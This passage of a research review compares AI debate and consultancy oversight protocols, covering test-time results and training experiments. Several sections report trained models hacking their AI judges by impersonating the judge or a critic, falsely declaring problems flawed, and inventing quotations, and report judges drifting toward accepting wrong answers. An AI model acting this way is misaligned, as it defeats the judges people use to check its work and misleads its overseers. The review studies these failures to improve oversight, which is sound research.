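The causes in the table are less certain than the changes themselves. Carro and colleagues, for instance, suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. This would explain why model judges gained so much on Khan and colleagues' hidden stories but little on facts the models had probably seen in training.

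Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close in ability to the debater, and the small open models were too weak. But human judges benefited from debate, even though Carro and colleagues consider their gap the largest. An explanation that lets debate fail when the gap is too small or too large can fit almost any results unless someone specifies the limits beforehand. The researchers call the explanation tentative, partly because they did not vary the gap directly.

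### What to check when two papers conflict

The following order starts with checks that need only the published figures. Later ones require the papers' methods sections and appendices.

1. Calculate one protocol's lead over the other in each paper, then the difference between the two leads and its margin of error. If the margin is larger than the difference, there may be no conflict to explain.
2. Check what each paper compared the protocol with. If one used assigned consultancy and the other open consultancy, work out how often each consultant was right.
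3. Convert both results to the same measure. The shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepted are enough to calculate most others.
4. Work out what a rule without a judge would score, such as tossing a coin between the answers on offer, accepting every answer or always trusting the better expert.
5. Compare what the judge could see and how many options it had.
6. Compare the judges and experts by their accuracy on the actual questions, and note any training for their roles.
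7. Compare the budgets, then look for failed runs and excluded questions.
8. If several settings still differ, treat the cause as unknown until an experiment changes them one at a time.

Two studies got opposite results on whether debate beats double consultancy. Debate led by 77% to 75% in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment on 433 questions, but trailed by 49.2% to 57.0% in Jiang and colleagues' study. Debate's lead therefore differs by almost 10 points between the studies. If the protocols gave different results on 30% of the questions in each study, the margin of error on that difference would be about 7 points, so the conflict is probably real. But the 2-point lead in the first study could easily be due to chance, so that study did not establish that debate was better.

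Although the baselines have the same name, Arnesen and colleagues trained their consultants to persuade and assigned them answers, while Jiang and colleagues' experts defended answers they had chosen. Both studies report judge accuracy, and random guessing would score 50%. With debate, Arnesen and colleagues' judge scored far above 50%, while Jiang and colleagues' judges did no better than guessing.

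The two studies still differ greatly in task and judge, and either difference could explain the conflict. The first study used hidden stories and a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned to judge. The second used full-view, expert-level questions and two small judges with no special training. The simplest test would be to rerun Jiang and colleagues' debates and double consultancies and give the same transcripts to both their original judges and a stronger judge trained on debates. If debate overtakes double consultancy only with the new judge, the original judges were the main reason debate came last. If debate still trails with the new judge, the questions or the way the experts argued are more likely to be the reason.

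## Checking whether the ranking holds when models are trained

Most rankings so far come from experiments with expert models that were not trained in the protocol. Once training uses the judge's verdict as a reward and the model drifts towards mistakes the judge accepts, the protocol that ranked first without that training may no longer rank first.

Suppose that with one protocol a judge is right about 90% of answers, but always accepts a solution that says the problem is faulty and stops there. Such solutions are rare at first, so they barely lower the judge's accuracy. With another protocol, the judge is right only 80% of the time, but its errors follow no pattern. The first protocol ranks higher in the test, but a model trained with it gets more reward for dismissing a problem than for trying to solve it, so it will dismiss more and more of them. Under the second protocol, right answers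 get more reward on average than any kind of wrong one, so the model keeps improving despite the judge's errors.

### Rising reward and falling accuracy

To detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the scoring, researchers need an answer key that they keep out of training. If the judge accepts more and more answers while the share of right ones stays flat or falls, the model is hacking the judge.

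Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to GSM8K problems. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but only about 20% of the answers were right, both before and after. If $a$ is the share of right answers, the gap between acceptance and accuracy is

$$(1-a)\times(\text{share of wrong answers accepted}) - a\times(\text{share of right answers rejected}),$$

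which can never exceed $1-a$. A model that is right 20% of the time therefore leaves room for a gap of 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured 73.5. The low accuracy was deliberate, because the model had to answer without reasoning first. When it could reason step by step and was right about 80% of the time, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Two training experiments can thus show very different amounts of hacking just because one model had more wrong answers to disguise.

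Adding judges did not solve the problem. A panel that accepted an answer only when judges from three model families all agreed still accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44%. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the model's, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems itself. Oversight protocols are most needed when the judge is weaker than the model, and such a judge often can't solve the problems, so this remedy is less useful there.

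### Training with and without a critic

In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic can prevent reward hacking. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

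In the baseline, the judge read the model's solution and voted on whether the final answer was right. In debate, the judge also read a critique by a second copy of the model, whose reward was the share of votes that went against the solver. A third version used the answer key as the reward, to estimate how well training could go with perfect supervision.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
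|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge who reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training with the answer key, although this figure depends on a single run with the key. The difference after the peak is more important. The baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less, as measured by MCC. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Comparing peaks favours the baseline because it assumes that someone stops training at the best moment, which nobody could identify on a task without an answer key.

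The baseline is similar to the trained open consultancy that Fabien Roger expected to beat debate on QuALITY, but it did not beat debate on these mathematics problems.

The transcripts show that the baseline model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of its answers after 30% of the training and in almost all of them by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver in debate still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not impersonate anyone.

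Tricks like these may spread quickly because they work on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded using the answer key did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. This gap grew only a little for the model rewarded using the judge. The ability to persuade the judge evidently carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did.

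The solver trained more slowly in debate than in the baseline, which complicates the comparison. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of the baseline's. Only about half of each batch trained the solver, and the rest trained the critic. Debate therefore needed more steps to reach its peak, but slower training could also have delayed the hacking. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so none tested the lower rate. Slower training doesn't obviously explain why debate reached a higher peak and then stayed there, but a baseline at the lower rate would be a useful check.

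### When replies start to matter

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. They also tested a version in which the solver could reply to the critique. The judge stayed reliable longest with both the critique and the reply, next longest with the critique alone, and was hacked fastest in the baseline. The solver's accuracy was also highest with both and lowest in the baseline. With the weakened judge, the critique and the reply, the solver reached almost the same accuracy as with the normal judge and the critique alone. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, they found no benefit from the reply.

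At test time, by contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that replies neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because false objections were rare. When trained with the weakened judge and no reply, the critic learned to make such objections, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. A reply lets the solver point out these falsehoods, although the solver also learned to answer in capital letters and accuse the critic. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it separately.

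The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. In both the baseline and debate, training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about a model that has learned to deceive, because prompted behavior is much easier to unlearn than a trained habit.

### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate worked in this experiment only with a limit on the length of critiques. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that, in preliminary runs without a limit, long critiques won almost every time and the solver's accuracy collapsed. When the critic wins whether or not the answer is correct, training does not reward the solver for correct answers.

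To solve this, the researchers limited critiques and replies to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to the excess. The limit applied only to the visible text, so the critic's private reasoning could be any length. Results were similar at all three limits, although critics with 150 words became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers consider the limit a compromise, since 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

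*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment with a looser limit. Each turn could run to 768 tokens, several times the length of Kenton and colleagues' critiques. They trained Qwen3-30B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer of two debate versions, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then condemn it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions.

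Even so, the solver's accuracy kept rising. With the weak judge, both versions of debate ended with accuracy between that of a baseline without a critic and that of a model trained on the answer key. The solver can improve because it needs only a reward that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a harsh critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, right answers still earn four times as much reward as wrong ones.

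The two kinds of judge error affect the solver differently. If the solver learns to get wrong answers accepted, training reinforces those answers. If a critic learns to get right answers rejected, the solver's reward becomes weaker and noisier but may still favour right answers, until the critic wins nearly every time. MCC falls in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

People who care only about the final model might tolerate a dishonest critic. Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer after training and compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the facts. But the solver and critic share the same weights, so a model that learns to bluff in one role could also bluff in the other, which neither experiment tests.

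*RLAC* (2025) restrains the critic differently, by having it name one specific test that the answer is likely to fail. An external validator then checks whether the answer fails that test. The critic therefore earns no reward for long or emphatic criticism unless the flaw is real. The method needs a reliable way to check each claim, such as running a program, and many tasks that call for oversight don't have one.

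### Whether the critic needs training

Irving and colleagues proposed training both sides of a debate against each other. If a prompted critic works as well, most of the difficulty that this training adds is unnecessary.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by Gould, Martin and colleagues, tests this with an inexpensive imitation of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique. A weaker judge scores the resulting debates. The researchers can then calculate what would happen if the solver submitted the most successful of ten solutions, and if the critic also used the most damaging of ten critiques. This takes about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question.

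On programming problems with no critic, choosing the solution the judge rated highest raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy, which is reward hacking without any training. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference, and the same was true of replies. Adding a reply helped on programming problems and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs in the language Lean. On the programming problems and puzzles, debate also beat a solver given enough extra thinking tokens to match the debate's length.

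The main analysis used only 28 questions, so Gould and colleagues could have missed a small benefit from stronger critics. A follow-up comment on the post found that averaging the judge's scores over extra critiques helped a lot, but picking the harshest critique added little except on programming problems with replies. Some of the apparent benefit of a stronger opponent may therefore come from a less noisy score.

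Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fixed critics. In their preliminary runs, debate with a critic that did not learn did no better than the baseline, and they say it is essential to train the critic alongside the solver. The two results may be compatible, because a fixed critic may cope with the errors found by choosing among 50 solutions but not with those that only long training produces. Testing this requires comparing fixed and learning critics in otherwise identical training runs, which Wells and colleagues list among their missing controls.

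### Why the training results differ

Arnesen and colleagues trained models to argue assigned sides, so they could measure whether the judge became more accurate but not whether the model gave better answers. For each turn, their method sampled two speeches for the same side, continued the debate from each one to the end, and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

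The speeches suggest why debate training made the judge more accurate and consultancy training did not. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before this training. The trained consultant quoted less than before, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first. When an untrained GPT-4o replaced the judge, the ranking of debaters by win rate barely changed (a correlation of 0.98), but the ranking of consultants changed much more (0.51). The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on their own judge.

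| Study | Task | Expert model and judge | Optimisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Hidden stories | Llama 3 8B; GPT-4-Turbo trained to judge | Training on preferred speeches | Judge accuracy rose with debate, not with consultancy |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Hard mathematics | Gemini 2.5 Flash class; Flash Lite | Reinforcement learning | Higher peak, slower hacking |
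| Wells and colleagues | Easier mathematics | Qwen3-30B; Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | Solver improved, critic exploited the judge |
| Gould and colleagues | Code, puzzles and proofs | Claude Sonnet 4.6; Qwen3.6-35B | Choosing among samples | A critic helped, a stronger critic hardly did |

Task difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement between the two reinforcement learning experiments. Kenton and colleagues say that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and suspect that this is why its reasoning had to be cut short. Such a model can improve by learning to fit what it knows into less space. Kenton and colleagues' model had to learn harder mathematics, and it had more to gain from tricks when it failed.

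The results also depend on the judge. When Wells and colleagues replaced Llama with a copy of the expert model, all four kinds of training did about equally well, because the new judge made almost no mistakes at the start. The result with Llama, the weaker judge, is also uncertain because it comes from one random seed and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts.

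### What sets the pace of hacking

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) examined whether hacking depends on how far the judge lags behind the model or on the judge's own weaknesses. If it depends on the lag, results from today's pairs of models and judges could help predict those of later pairs, but if it depends on the judge's weaknesses, researchers need to test each judge. The paper compared these explanations in 12 pairs on GSM8K, without a critic. The models had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion.

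No pair improved its accuracy on new problems by more than about 4 points, although the judges accepted more answers in every pair where Wang recorded this. In the worst case, a judge with one billion parameters ended up accepting every answer, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Training the larger model on the answer key instead of a judge's reward raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge's reward was the problem for that model. The smaller model made no clear progress even with the key.

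Wang measured the depth of hacking as the share of initially rejected kinds of wrong answers that the judge had come to accept. More precisely, if $f_0$ is the share of wrong answers accepted at the start and $f$ the share accepted later, the depth is

$$h = \frac{f-f_0}{1-f_0}.$$

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended with a lower $h$ (a rank correlation of −0.69). Larger judges also did better than smaller ones from the same family, but size predicted performance poorly across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the final depth ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo.

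In the two comparisons Wang had planned, the gap in ability between judge and model did not predict how quickly hacking developed. In one, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over its model than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over a stronger model. $h$ reached 0.5 after about 26 steps with the smaller judge and 90 with the larger one, the opposite of what would be expected if a larger lead delayed hacking.

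This evidence favours testing the judge itself, but 12 pairs are too few to rule out an effect of the gap in ability between judge and model. Only one judge was smaller than the model it scored, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did. The study therefore hardly covers the case oversight protocols are meant for, where the judge is weaker than the model. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge doesn't show which factor matters either, because weakening a judge changes both its own ability and its gap from the model.

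### Protocols that still need a joint test

These experiments did not compare most pairs of protocols using models trained under them. Arnesen and colleagues evaluated double consultancy, but their consultants had been trained to persuade a judge who heard from only one consultant. None of the experiments trained models under double consultancy, disagreement resolution or decomposition, and none used people as judges.

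In the variant closest to decomposition, Kenton and colleagues used no critic and required the solver to present its solution as short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. A better test would let the solver write freely and have a separate model divide the solution into parts, since a solver that chooses the parts could learn to leave out the faulty one. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the better one also failed, because hacking was faster than in the baseline.

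A fair comparison under training would hold several things equal:

1. **The starting point.** Every protocol should use the same model, judge and problems. The model needs room to improve, and the judge should make enough mistakes for hacking to be possible.
2. **The solver's training.** The learning rate and the number of solutions used for training should match. Since a critic adds computation, the baseline also needs a second version with the same total computation.
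3. **The visible text.** Limits should cover every role, and versions with several turns should test both who speaks last and how many turns there are.
4. **The effort spent on prompts and settings.** Each protocol should get the same number of trial runs before the comparison begins.
5. **The stopping point.** Researchers should choose it in advance and report accuracy there as well as at the peak, with both of the judge's error rates.

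Each protocol also needs several runs with different seeds, and debate needs a control with a fixed critic. Wells and colleagues estimated that one four-turn debate run of 100 steps cost about $250. Running five protocols with three seeds each on a model of the same size would therefore cost at most about $3,750, excluding trial runs.
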